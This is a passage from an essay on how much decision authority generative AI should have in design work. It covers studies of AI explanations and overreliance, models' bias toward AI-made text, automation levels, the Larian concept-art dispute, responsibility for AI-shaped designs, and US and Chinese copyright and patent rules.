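Research in other fields has found similar effects. Communications of the ACM describes a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Harvard's engineering school reports earlier work in which people accepted wrong AI suggestions even when they could have decided correctly on their own. In medicine, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) covers an experiment with doctors and laypeople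 in which explanations seemed to do more harm than good in some situations.

The wording of an explanation can also influence a choice. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people chose between a more and a less sustainable option after reading explanations from a language model. Explanations that presented sustainability as a benefit, or mentioned what other people do, moved choices towards the sustainable option. When explanations did neither, choices were at chance. The effect of the longer texts was not due to their length. A model that describes concept A as "effortless" and concept B as "cautious" might influence a design team in the same way, even if it gives both fair scores.

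However, explanations do not always persuade. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested AI advice on hospital shift plans with and without explanations. Participants liked the explanations, but these did not make them accept more advice or feel more confident. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they were judging. In design, a manager might similarly read the explanation for the top-ranked concept and look less at the drawings.

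### How well models judge concepts

The better results with AI help at MIT Solve suggest that GPT-4's verdicts contained some useful information. We can't infer from them how good its judgement was on subjective criteria, because the improvement could have come mostly from objective rejections, such as those of teams that had not built anything yet. People who followed the subjective verdicts more closely did not choose better, as they should have if those verdicts had also been sound.

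Lane and colleagues also note that the same prompt and proposal can produce different percentages on different runs, and they used one fixed set of verdicts for everyone. They suggest combining several models or runs, which would even out chance variation but would not remove a preference that all the models share.

One such preference could be for AI-made work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), cited in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), found that language models acting as evaluators favour text they generated themselves. Their finding concerns text in general, so it's uncertain how strongly it applies to design concepts, especially drawn ones. But a studio that asks one model to write five concepts and then rank them alongside a designer's has reason to worry that the model will favour its own.

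A model is biased toward AI-made concepts if it prefers them to human-made ones that people consider equally good when they don't know the origin of either. Ranking AI-made concepts at the top is not enough to show bias, since potential customers also preferred GPT-4's ideas in the product study by Terwiesch and colleagues.

To check for this, a studio could have a model rewrite the designer's concept in the model's own style and ask for a new ranking. Such rewriting made little difference to human raters in that study. If the concept ranks higher with the same content, the ranking depends partly on style. People may make this mistake too. La Nación's *El origen de los malos resultados con IA* (2026) summarises a working paper that warns that evaluators may mistake the fluency of AI-generated text for quality, and adds that committees have always penalised novel ideas because they look risky.

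Design-tool researchers sometimes use AI judges to test whether their tools work. In *FlexMind*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice and the habit of testing only students or novices. They also cite work in which language models' reasons for their risk assessments were often generic and needed a lot of human checking. If an AI judge favours AI-made work, it will tend to give good ratings to a tool that produces more of it.

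GPT-4 is old, and current models may well judge concepts better. That would improve quality but could make it harder for people to keep paying attention. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it may cost an organisation to motivate people to oversee it. A manager who has checked fifty rankings and found nothing wrong has little reason to study the next one, and so could miss a mistake in it.

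### From screening proposals to choosing a studio's own concept

A design studio can't simply apply the results from MIT Solve, because it makes a different kind of choice. A screener decides whether a stranger's proposal deserves another reading, and the next judge can still reject a weak one that gets through. A studio usually picks one concept from a handful, and that choice determines what everybody works on for the next few months.

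The screeners also had little time. In a working-paper version of the 2025 analysis, Lane and Boussioux link the reliance on explanations to high cognitive load, when a task demands a lot of mental effort at once. Designers who spend an afternoon with three concepts are under less pressure and can ask questions, build a model or show the concepts to a cleaner, so they may question an explanation that a hurried screener would accept. But when a client wants a decision by the end of a meeting, designers face much the same pressure as the screeners.

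Cross found that designers are also reluctant to give up their own early ideas. A designer might dismiss a model's sound criticism because she likes her concept, or use its praise to silence a sceptical colleague. The MIT Solve experiment provides no evidence on either behaviour, because nobody in it was judging their own work.

The biggest difference is that a studio can change the options, while the screeners could only pass or reject a proposal. A design team comparing the two sign-up concepts might notice that A loses on privacy only because it copies the whole contact record. The team could change it to copy just a name and an email address. If this raises A's privacy score from 3 to 7, A wins with both sets of weights. In the second case, it scores 9 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 7.6, against 7.2 for the other concept. If the ranking already shows a clear winner, the team may stop discussing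 the options before anyone thinks of changing one.

FlexMind, a tool built by Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, is meant to keep such discussions going. It lists an idea's weaknesses, suggests ways to address each one, and then points out the weaknesses of those remedies. Designers can add their own concerns and explore several ideas in parallel, and they make the choice themselves. In a controlled study with 20 participants, people using FlexMind explored ideas in more depth than people using ChatGPT, and domain experts judged their ideas to be better. The study is small, but it suggests that a model can help designers select a concept without choosing one for them. FlexMind still influences what designers think about, because it suggests both the ideas and their weaknesses.

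### Better choices and human choices

A studio may want both concepts that turn out well on average and a person who truly chooses between them, but these are separate goals. The screeners who worked without AI made their choices entirely themselves, but they separated strong proposals from weak ones less well than those who saw GPT-4's verdicts. Someone who copied a good model's verdicts without reading the proposals might get even better results, but would not be choosing between them.

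Between these extremes, it is harder to tell who is choosing. When GPT-4 gave reasons for a subjective rejection, the pass rate for the same proposals fell from about 76 to 44 per cent. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, roughly 32 of every 100 decisions must have depended on whether the screener saw the explained verdict. The screeners may still have been choosing. A screener who reads an objection, checks it against the application and finds it convincing has made the choice herself, just as she would after talking to a colleague. Cao calls this reflective uptake.

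If most screeners had done this, however, they should have followed GPT-4's good objections more often than its bad ones, and verdicts with explanations should have led to better decisions than verdicts without them. None of the analyses found such an improvement. According to Wright, the newest version concludes that explanations suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which a person rejects a mistaken recommendation. A person who can't tell good advice from bad may still get good results if the advice is usually good, but those results are due to the model.

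Having a person choose the concept may also have benefits that a rating of the concept would not measure. Market Business News' *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* (2026) describes an experiment with 403 employees of the fashion company H&M, who developed ideas for using shop space more sustainably. Some used GPT-4o throughout, some started with it and finished alone, and some began alone and used it afterwards. All spent half their time selecting and explaining a proposal. Those who had time to work independently felt more strongly that the idea was theirs, especially if they had come up with the first version. People with a stronger sense of ownership were also more willing to promote the idea within the company.

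These findings come from a survey taken straight after the exercise, and the experiment varied the whole sequence of work, so it can't isolate the effect of selecting. Feeling that an idea is one's own also differs from having controlled it, as the students who made similar websites showed. But a concept needs people who will defend it when money is short, and a team that merely accepted a ranking may have few arguments for it.

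A studio needs separate tests for whether its concept choices are better and whether its people are making them. The first requires independent judges or, preferably, evidence from users. For the second, the studio can change the team's priorities and see what happens to the result. If the railway company's team decides that privacy matters as much as ease, concept B should overtake an unchanged concept A. If the model still ranks A first and the team still accepts it, the team's priorities are not determining the choice.

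## How much authority a generative system should have

If a team accepts a model's top-ranked concept regardless of the team's own priorities, the ranking is the decision, even if the team calls it advice. That isn't always a mistake, because some decisions turn out better when people leave them to a more reliable person or system. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained when such deference makes sense in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

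For Raz, advice adds a reason to those a person is already weighing, while an authority's instruction replaces some of those reasons, so she stops weighing them herself. In one of his examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who should base his ruling on the reasons that apply to them. But if they then weigh his ruling against their old arguments and decide for themselves, there was no point in going to him.

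Raz held that a person is normally justified in following an authority if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by relying on her own judgement. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, most people would not let even an excellent matchmaker choose their spouse.

Raz was writing about law and government and did not apply his account to design himself, but it fits some design tasks well. Suppose a designer wants people with poor eyesight to be able to read the sign-up page for the rail card. Software that measures the contrast between text and background is usually a more reliable test of this than looking at her own screen. If her grey text fails the test, she should change the grey, even if it looks readable to her. She keeps her goal and is more likely to achieve it.

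Whether the cleaners' backs matter more than the passengers' legroom is a different kind of question. Showing that a system answers it better than the team would require a standard for what is better, which is what the team has to settle. The team also owes the cleaners a decision it can defend to them, and it can't defend one by saying that the model ranked them second. The test can also fit creative work badly, because it works best when people can say in advance what acting better would mean, and Petra couldn't have done that.

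*On the nature of designer autonomy* (Sawant, 2025), a master's thesis, gives a reason for designers to keep control of problem framing as well. It divides a designer's autonomy into authenticity, acting on her own beliefs without being manipulated, and agency, putting those beliefs into practice independently. She exercises both when framing a problem, because framing sets the priorities for everything else. Sawant framed a problem with an AI tool, studied the experience, and concluded that it helps to control the pace, know the tool, have a sense of one's role and be explicit about one's moral and political views. These conclusions come from one designer's account of one activity, so they are weak evidence about other designers.

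### Handing over part of a decision

A studio can hand part of a decision to a generative system and keep the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who studied automation in fields such as aviation, divided work into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Süner-Pla-Cerdà (2026) explains in *Balancing Automation With Designerly Autonomy* that the problem is then which functions to automate and to what extent, not simply whether to automate.

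One scale of automation for decisions has ten levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At the next three levels, it lists all the options, narrows them down to a few, or suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9, it acts without asking and tells people less and less about it, and at level 10, it ignores them. Levels 5 and 6 may look almost the same on a settings page, but if the designer is away, a level 5 system waits for approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead when the time runs out.

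The four functions apply to each of the four decisions in a design project. In the train project, a system could do the following:

| Decision | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Collect complaints from passengers and cleaners | Notice that many concern newspapers | Make newspapers the subject of the project | Rewrite the brief |
| Concept generation | Find bins used on other railways | Point out kinds of solution nobody has tried | Discard ideas before anyone sees them | Draw the remaining concepts |
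| Concept selection | Collect costs and test results | Score concepts with the team's weights | Pick the winner | Start the detailed design |
| Value setting | List the people affected and what they have said | Show where their interests conflict | Put one group's interests first | Write that priority into the requirements |

A system most obviously has authority in the "deciding" column, but the other functions can also involve decisions. A system that collects complaints only from passengers has narrowed how the problem is framed before anyone discusses it. Bram's agent was assigned to make posters, but it also discarded most of them.

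For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues were willing to automate information gathering and analysis to a high degree, provided the system was reliable. For risky decisions, they thought the computer should only suggest an option. A bad poster is much less dangerous than an air traffic control error, so a studio can reasonably let a system make some decisions, but people disagree about which ones.

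### Keeping the abstract decisions human

*Computational Reification of Creativity* (Naqvi, Khadar and Kaur, 2025), a paper for a workshop at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, makes the most cautious proposal. It recommends that people keep abstract tasks, such as coming up with ideas and making decisions, and give AI only concrete, well-defined ones. The paper applies this division to eight characteristics of creative work described by the psychologist Keith Sawyer. People should stay in charge of exploration, reflection, deliberate intention and ambiguity, which means finding the problem through open-ended trial and error. AI can take on much of iteration, learning from failure, working with constraints, and emergence, in which ideas appear through making things.

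Naqvi and colleagues' best argument is that a person who only approves results is no longer really taking part. Creators become curators and may lose the habit of thinking for themselves. The researchers would therefore like AI tools to ask designers questions, offer counterarguments and gradually reduce their help as the designer learns.

The proposal draws on interviews with ten junior students, ten senior students and eight professionals, reported in *Catalyst for Creativity or a Hollow Trend?* (Naqvi, He and Kaur, 2025). The professionals worried about losing traditional creativity and basic design skills, while the junior students were more enthusiastic and saw AI as a collaborator. Senior students and professionals wanted beginners to learn the foundations first, and some suggested restricting beginners' access to the tools. But people at all levels found the tools of limited use for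 making meaningful designs, and designers said their work needs human intervention and control. All the participants had already used generative AI, so the study leaves out designers who refuse to use it. Because the study reports what designers value and fear, it can't establish that designs get worse when AI takes on abstract tasks.

The main difficulty is telling abstract tasks from concrete ones, as with Petra's regrouping of the classrooms. The workshop paper has the same difficulty. It warns against delegating ideation, yet suggests that AI could generate varied ideas to help with emergence. It also lets AI propose constraints that help frame the problem, as long as people have the final say.

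Naqvi and colleagues compare this kind of delegation to using a calculator for repetitive arithmetic. But unlike a sum, a request to refine a layout has many right answers, and choosing among them may involve values. The product manager's request for a sign-up page looked like a concrete task, but the model produced a page with the newsletter box already ticked. Leaving abstract decisions to humans is a sensible default for framing and value setting, but someone also has to look for the decisions hidden in concrete tasks.

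### Sharing authority as the work changes

Researchers who study co-creation, in which people and AI systems both contribute to a piece of work, usually avoid a fixed division of authority. Their best argument is that designers need different things at different times. A designer who is looking for ideas may welcome an interruption that she would hate an hour before a deadline. The problem and the solution develop together, so nobody can predict at the start exactly when her needs will change.

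In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) found this attitude among ten design professionals. The participants read a 21-card story about a team designing a hiking trail app with help from an AI agent called Idy. At many points they said what Idy could do, then lifted a flap to see the researchers' suggestion and criticised it.

Participants were happy to let an agent take notes, organise files, keep track of versions, remind them of forgotten ideas and offer counter-examples. Most wanted it to handle routine, low-risk work and leave creative decisions to people. When Idy, the agent in the story, turned a designer's spoken idea into images without further instructions, one participant objected that he would want to be in control at that stage. He also didn't trust an agent to merge the team's ideas, because it would miss the conversations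 behind them. Another said she would welcome any suggestion while playing with ideas, but not when she was under pressure and had a plan to carry out.

Many participants didn't want to share control with clients either. They preferred a separate space where clients could comment without changing the design. This may protect the work from bad changes, but it also protects the designers' position. Their wish for human control therefore can't be assumed to represent what everyone affected by the design wants. The group was also unusual, since seven of the ten had research jobs and all worked in the UK, and they were imagining an agent rather than using one.

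From these sessions, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues developed a framework that describes the roles of the designer and the agent along five dimensions: how complex the task is, how closely they collaborate, how much creative influence each has, how responsible each is and how actively each takes part. In a client meeting, for instance, the designer would lead the conversation and the agent would quietly take notes. When the team sorts its reference pictures, the agent would do most of the sorting and the designer would check that everything is in a sensible place.

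The framework is useful for planning a task, but the researchers have not yet tested it. It also leaves open who changes the roles. In the example of the reference pictures, the agent decides when to involve the designer. If it never involves her, she may not realise there was anything to discuss. The framework can also give an agent high responsibility for a task, although an agent can't bear the consequences of a bad result. Shared authority therefore works best if the designer controls when the agent gains more of it and can see what the agent did while she was busy.

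### More automation and more control

The first two positions assume that when a machine does more, a person controls less. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) disagrees. In Süner-Pla-Cerdà's summary, he treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants systems to be high on both. One of his examples is a digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer choose the subject and the moment, see a preview and override the settings.

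A camera is an imperfect comparison for generative AI, because a photographer sees the scene before taking the picture, while someone who types a prompt sees only the result. Süner-Pla-Cerdà reports how industrial designers experience this, using 105 questionnaires, 34 records of work with AI tools and 18 interviews collected by design students in Ankara. The designers liked the tools' speed and even their help with framing problems, but they had more difficulty once they knew what they wanted. They had to translate a visual idea into text, try again when that failed and move files between several tools, which used up much of the time they had saved.

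They wanted familiar layers and canvases, ways to edit part of a result, and quick feedback. One student team designed a concept for a tool that tries out colours and materials on a product, in which the system would do all the rendering but have no authority over the product's form. Because these were student concepts, they illustrate how a tool could combine automation and control but don't prove that it works.

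*How generative AI shapes designers’ cultural heritage revitalization intention* found a pattern that fits Shneiderman's view. Designers who saw the system as more autonomous felt less ownership of the work (coefficients of −0.431 for experienced designers and −0.535 for early-career designers). Designers felt more ownership when the process was more transparent (0.315 and 0.297) and when they interacted with the system in more depth (0.312 and 0.334). A tool might therefore restore some of the lost sense of ownership by showing what it is doing and responding to several rounds of changes.

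Control also takes effort. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Creative Control in Designer-AI Co-Creation*, Gong and Chen (2026) asked 226 designers and design students in China to read one of two stories about using AI to explore the look of a smart speaker. In one, the designer set the direction and the AI carried it out. In the other, the AI led the exploration and the designer selected and refined the results. Participants then rated their mental effort, creativity and sense of ownership.

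The researchers estimated how control affected creativity through each of the other two ratings:

indirect effect = a × b

Control had a positive indirect effect on creativity of 0.16 through the sense of ownership and a negative one of −0.07 through mental effort. For experienced designers, the positive effect was stronger and the negative effect weaker. The two effects add up to 0.09 in favour of more control, but this sum leaves out any effect that doesn't pass through ownership or mental effort.

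Participants in this experiment did not design a speaker, and the creativity questions came from a scale that measures people's confidence in their own creativity, so the results concern how creative people expect to feel. The experiment assigned control at random but not ownership or effort, so the explanation is less certain than the effect of control itself. Still, the experiment is a useful warning against adding controls to a tool without considering who will use them. An experienced designer may enjoy twenty settings that would overwhelm a beginner, so Shneiderman's position depends on having a few good controls in the right places.

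### Letting the better predictor choose

A bolder position is that people should delegate concept selection when a system predicts success better than they do. Suppose the railway company agrees that the form should let as many people as possible apply for the discount card without help. If a model can predict which of two layouts will achieve this and the designers can't, Raz's test favours following the model. The designers would act better on a reason they already have, and few people would say they must decide for themselves where to put an address field.

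The idea is much older than generative AI. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which simple statistical methods generally predicted outcomes at least as well as trained clinicians. Confident, experienced experts can still be less accurate than a formula, and there is no obvious reason why designers should be an exception. If a system judged better than the designers, insisting on a human choice would mean giving passengers a worse form to protect the designers' pride.

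But the system must be the better predictor, and there is little evidence that it is for design concepts. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing solutions to real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. AI improved the quality of their ideas but barely improved how accurately they chose among them, and human judgement remained valuable in making that choice. At MIT Solve, too, following GPT-4 more closely on subjective criteria did not produce better choices. Neither result rules out a system that selects well on its own. The Procter & Gamble experiment had no condition in which AI made the choice alone.

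The more serious problem is deciding what counts as success. If the railway company counts only newsletter subscribers, even a perfectly accurate predictor may wrongly favour the page with the ticked box, because someone chose the wrong measure. A predictor trained on past products may also have little evidence for judging a really new concept, though people may not do much better.

A company can often test small choices instead of relying on anyone's prediction. It can show each layout of a form to a few hundred passengers, see who completes it and ask those who gave up what went wrong. It can't do this with two kinds of train bin that each need an expensive mould. The case for delegation is therefore strongest where the company has many similar past results and a goal it would still defend after seeing what the system chose.

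### People with ideas but no craft skills

The debate about designers' control can overlook people who had little control before. One of the railway's cleaners, for example, might have an idea for a newspaper container but be unable to draw it. Without AI, she would have to persuade a designer to listen and then hope the drawing showed what she meant. With an image generator, she could bring a picture to the meeting and correct it herself. If the system makes many decisions about line, light and perspective, she gains more influence over the decision she cares about.

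Naqvi and colleagues describe this wider access as one of the main attractions of image generators, since people can now express visual ideas without traditional artistic skills. The Procter & Gamble experiment suggests that AI can also help people work outside their own specialism. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they used it. People working alone with AI also did as well as pairs without it. All the participants were professionals, so the experiment doesn't show how well a complete outsider would do.

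Helping beginners by giving AI more authority is difficult because beginners need the most help with execution but are also the least able to see what the system has decided for them. A cleaner, for example, can tell at once that the container in a picture is too high for her to reach, but she may not know that its lid would be impossible to manufacture or that its sharp edge breaks a safety rule. An expert can check those details without taking over the idea.

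Wider access is thus a strong argument for letting a generative system execute a design, but a much weaker one for letting it frame the design problem. If the generator turns the cleaner's container into another ordinary bin, the picture is nicer but no longer shows what made her container different, which was why she wanted a picture.

### Larian and the concept art for Divinity

A studio can run into trouble even if it gives AI no formal authority over creative decisions. This happened to Larian Studios, the maker of *Baldur's Gate 3*, in December 2025, shortly after it announced a new game, *Divinity*. According to The Express Tribune's *Larian CEO clarifies AI use in Divinity* (2025), Bloomberg first reported on 16 December that Larian's head, Swen Vincke, had encouraged the studio to experiment with generative AI.

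According to Bloomberg, developers at Larian used generative AI to explore ideas, improve presentations, write placeholder text and develop concept art, the early pictures used to work out how a game's characters and places will look. Larian promised that the finished game would contain no AI-generated content. Vincke thought everyone at the company was more or less happy with this arrangement, but Kotaku's *Larian Studios Leaning Into Generative AI Despite Internal Pushback* relayed Bloomberg's report that some staff had opposed it.

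Many players were angry. VGC's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing* reports that critics argued that using AI even at the concept stage meant replacing human ideas. Vincke replied that Larian employed 72 artists, including 23 concept artists, and was hiring more. He denied saying that the studio used AI to develop concept art. He said the artists developed it and AI was only for exploring things.

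In January 2026, Vincke announced in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that Larian would stop using generative AI tools during concept art development, so that "there can be no discussion about the origin of the art". In *Baldur's Gate 3 director u-turns on the use of AI art*, Jones attributes the session partly to the backlash. PC Gamer's *Larian swears off gen AI concept art tools* reports that other departments would continue to try the technology, in the hope of testing more ideas faster. Any model Larian used to make material for the game itself would have to be trained on data the studio owned.

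Vincke's distinction between exploring ideas and developing concept art resembles the distinction between advice and decision. It gives the artists the final say, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because early images can influence an artist even if she makes every later decision herself. Vincke attributed Larian's reversal to public doubt about where the art came from, so the reversal isn't evidence that AI had made the art worse or taken control away from the artists.

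The policy was also fairly easy to change. The game was still in development, and Larian had plenty of artists. Aftermath's *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made* also quotes Bloomberg's report that Vincke had seen no big efficiency gains from AI. The same change would have been much harder for a small studio that had dismissed its artists and built a game around generated images.

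### What separates the cases

Each of the four positions makes sense for some design tasks. To decide how much authority a system should have in a particular task, a studio can ask whether it can undo the result, whom the result affects, whether people agree on the criteria and whether anyone can check the outcome. For the railway company, the answers might look like this:

| Task | Can the studio undo it? | Who is affected? | Are the criteria agreed? | Can anyone check it? | Reasonable authority for the system |
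|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the contrast of text | Easily | Readers | Yes | Yes, by measuring | Decide |
| Make backgrounds for an internal presentation | Easily | The team | No, but little depends on it | Yes, at a glance | Decide and act |
| Choose between two layouts of a form | Easily | Passengers | Yes, if the team has agreed on a goal | Yes, by testing | Choose one for a trial |
| Choose a bin to manufacture | Hardly, once the moulds exist | Passengers, cleaners and the company | Only partly | Partly, with models and prototypes | Analyse and suggest |
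| Decide whose interests come first | On paper, but much of the design follows from it | Everyone who uses or cleans the train | No | Not against a right answer | Gather information and point out conflicts |

The amount of authority a generative system should have can change during a project. A team can delete a model's first proposal in a second, but designers become attached to early ideas, and after three weeks of work the proposal may be almost as hard to abandon as a finished mould. A studio should therefore consider whether people are likely to reverse a decision, as well as whether the software allows it.

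The number of people affected matters because a designer can give up her own control but not other people's. She alone bears the result if she lets a generator choose the colours of her personal website, but her consent is not enough if a generated design determines how high a cleaner has to reach. Larian's case also affects people who never use the tool, such as artists whose work a model may have been trained on.

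People can agree on a criterion but interpret it differently. Everyone at a railway company may agree that the sign-up page should "work well" but disagree about whether a passenger who decides not to join counts as a failure. They should settle that question before they let a system choose the page.

Whether anyone can check a result depends on who is involved as well as on the task. A designer looking at a drawing may not be able to tell whether a full container is too heavy, and a second AI model may be no better at judging this. A cleaner can find out in a minute by lifting a cardboard version filled with old newspapers.

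## Who answers for a design shaped by AI

Suppose the railway company orders four hundred of the containers before anyone has asked a cleaner to lift one. By spring, several cleaners have hurt their backs, and they want to know who decided that a container should hold so much paper. The product manager says the model proposed the size. The company behind the model says it sells a general tool and knew nothing about the train. The manufacturer says it followed the drawings.

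Someone should be answerable for the size, meaning that the cleaners can ask that person for reasons and that the person bears the consequences. Cao describes authorship similarly, as a position from which someone defends a work, responds to challenges, revises or withdraws it, and accepts what follows. To assign responsibility, people usually look for whoever controlled the decision. When a model has shaped the design, they can easily blame or credit someone or something else.

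### When blame and credit miss the person in control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" in an article about machines that keep learning while in use. Neither their makers nor their users can fully predict what such machines will do, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible. But someone may still be responsible even when a model's output was unpredictable. The product manager could not have predicted what size the model would propose, but she could have filled a prototype with newspapers and asked a cleaner to lift it. If she had the time and the authority, the cleaners can fairly ask why she didn't. If checking the weight was nobody's job, they can ask whoever divided the work. A gap remains only when everyone did what their position reasonably required and the harm happened anyway.

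Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described the opposite failure, in which a person takes the blame for something they could barely control. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

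In a design company, the person blamed is likely to be a junior designer who approves generated screens. If she has to approve 300 in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has 90 seconds for each, and she may have no power to change the prompt. When a customer complains about a pre-ticked newsletter box, the company can truthfully reply that a person approved the page, so she is easy to blame even though she had little chance to prevent the problem.

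People who do control their work can also be treated unfairly. Porsdam Mann and others (2023), whose argument Cao summarises, describe an asymmetry between credit and blame. A user who publishes a harmful AI output takes all the blame because she chose to publish it, but she gets only part of the credit for a good output because people attribute some of its quality to the system.

The experiments by Formosa and colleagues support only half of this. People gave the writer less credit as outside help increased, but they also held the writer less responsible, which doesn't fit the idea that users keep all the blame. The two claims may concern different things, since responsibility for producing a text is not the same as blame for harm it does after publication. The fall in responsibility is still worrying because a model, unlike a human assistant, cannot answer for a share of the work, so the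 responsibility taken from the writer may not pass to anybody else.

The way people describe an AI system can also affect who gets credit and who is held responsible. Cao cites work by Epstein and others (2020) in which calling an AI an "agent" shifted some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developers, even though the artist had made the final selection. A studio that advertises its "AI designer" may therefore get less credit for its work and be held less responsible for it.

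### What a designer must do to get copyright

The law has to settle credit only in the narrow sense of who has rights in a design. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that only human-made work can have copyright, that it judges each case separately, and that prompts alone are not enough to qualify.

The Office reasons that a prompt conveys an idea, while the model determines how to express it. Revising the prompt many times doesn't change this. Copyright depends on human work that people can perceive in the result. If a designer gives the model her own drawing and it remains visible in the output, she has copyright in that part. She can also protect a creative selection and arrangement of generated images, or creative changes to one of them, but the generated material stays unprotected.

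Under this rule, Lotte would get no copyright in the poster she picked out of forty. Bram would probably get none in his either. His reasons guided the poster throughout, but he changed its direction by typing, and the agent did all the drawing and layout.

The artist Jason Allen is challenging the rule in court. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, he applied in September 2022 to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that had just won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He did not disclose that he had used AI, but the Copyright Office already knew about the image. It asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney had generated, and refused registration when he would not.

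Allen says he refined the image through more than 600 prompts. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the nineteenth-century case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that a photograph could have copyright. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Sarony posed his sitter, Oscar Wilde, and arranged the costume and the light, whereas Allen could describe what he wanted but not determine exactly how it would look. Still, a tourist normally has copyright in a holiday snapshot that took her a second, and it is hard to believe she made more creative choices than Allen did.

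In August 2025, Allen asked the court to decide in his favour without a trial (Artificial Inventor Project, *Allen v Perlmutter*). The government replied with its own motion on 16 January 2026 (US Copyright Office, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early October 2026. Even if Allen loses, he may have a good claim to authorship in Cao's sense, provided that he wrote his prompts in response to what he saw and they changed what came next.

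### The butterfly chairs

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat work with a generator as creative, provided that users can show how they worked. The best-known case in which they refused began in August 2023, when a designer named Feng posted Midjourney images of transparent, butterfly-shaped chairs on the social network Xiaohongshu, along with the prompts, hoping that somebody would manufacture the chairs. *A Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that after talks with an interested party failed, the defendants used similar prompts in Midjourney, modified the results over several rounds and sold the chairs. Feng sued for 200,000 yuan over three of the images and lost in the Zhangjiagang People's Court in March 2025.

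The court accepted that a person can be the author of an image made with AI as a tool, but it wanted records of the process showing that the user had altered the first output through her own choices, for instance by refining prompts and adjusting settings. Feng could not provide enough records. She also could not reproduce the chairs in Midjourney with almost identical prompts, and the court saw the differences as a sign that the images did not express an author's choices.

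The inability to repeat an image is weak evidence, since a painter who flings paint at a canvas can't repeat the result either. With some generators, a user can get the same picture every time by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the noise, without making any more decisions about how the picture looks. The records the court asked for are more informative because they can show what the designer rejected and what changed afterwards.

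Technology's Legal Edge reports that Feng appealed the judgment without success, but The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* reports that neither side appealed. Both treat the judgment as final.

A court in Changshu, in the same province, had just protected a Midjourney picture of half a heart floating on water, completed by its reflection. The difference is that the Changshu plaintiff had refined the picture in Photoshop, as *Another Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Can Be Protected by Copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) makes clear, while Feng had claimed rights in Midjourney's first output.

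In November 2025, a Shanghai court rejected a copyright claim to six sets of Midjourney prompts, which it regarded as unordered lists without originality, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). The court left room for protecting more elaborate and specific prompts, according to Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026). Bram's written theme and criteria might therefore have a stronger claim to copyright than Lotte's single sentence, but the copyright would cover only his text, and others could still copy the poster.

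### Who conceived the design

A furniture company might prefer a design patent, which protects how a manufactured article looks. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) changed its approach to AI in November 2025 with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). Its February 2024 guidance had borrowed a test for joint inventors, based on how significant each person's contribution was. The USPTO now considers that test irrelevant when one person works with AI, because a model is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor.

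Inventorship depends on conception. The inventor must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, clear enough that carrying it out would take only ordinary skill. A general goal is not enough. The same standard applies to design patents.

A designer who draws a chair and asks a model to render it passes this test easily. She is much less certain to pass if she asks for a butterfly chair and first sees its shape on the screen. The USPTO accepts that tools may generate ideas, and notes that inventors may take ideas from books and conversations. But if the whole shape came from the model, she may have recognised a good design without conceiving it. For new plant varieties, the USPTO states that noticing what is special about a plant is not enough and that the inventor must have contributed to creating it, but the guidance has no matching statement about designs.

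The US patent office (USPTO) will seldom investigate on its own whether the people named on an application are the true inventors, since it presumes they are. The question is more likely to come up years later, when a competitor challenges the patent. In *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis therefore advises companies to document what people contributed. The USPTO's guidance does not bind the courts. Garg and Chagoya Cortés' *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (2026) still treated it as current in March, and the USPTO does not seem to have replaced it since.

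If a designer made a chair in one of four ways, the tests would probably come out like this:

| What the designer did | US copyright | Chinese copyright | US design patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the first image from one prompt | No | Very unlikely | Doubtful, because she first saw the design in the output |
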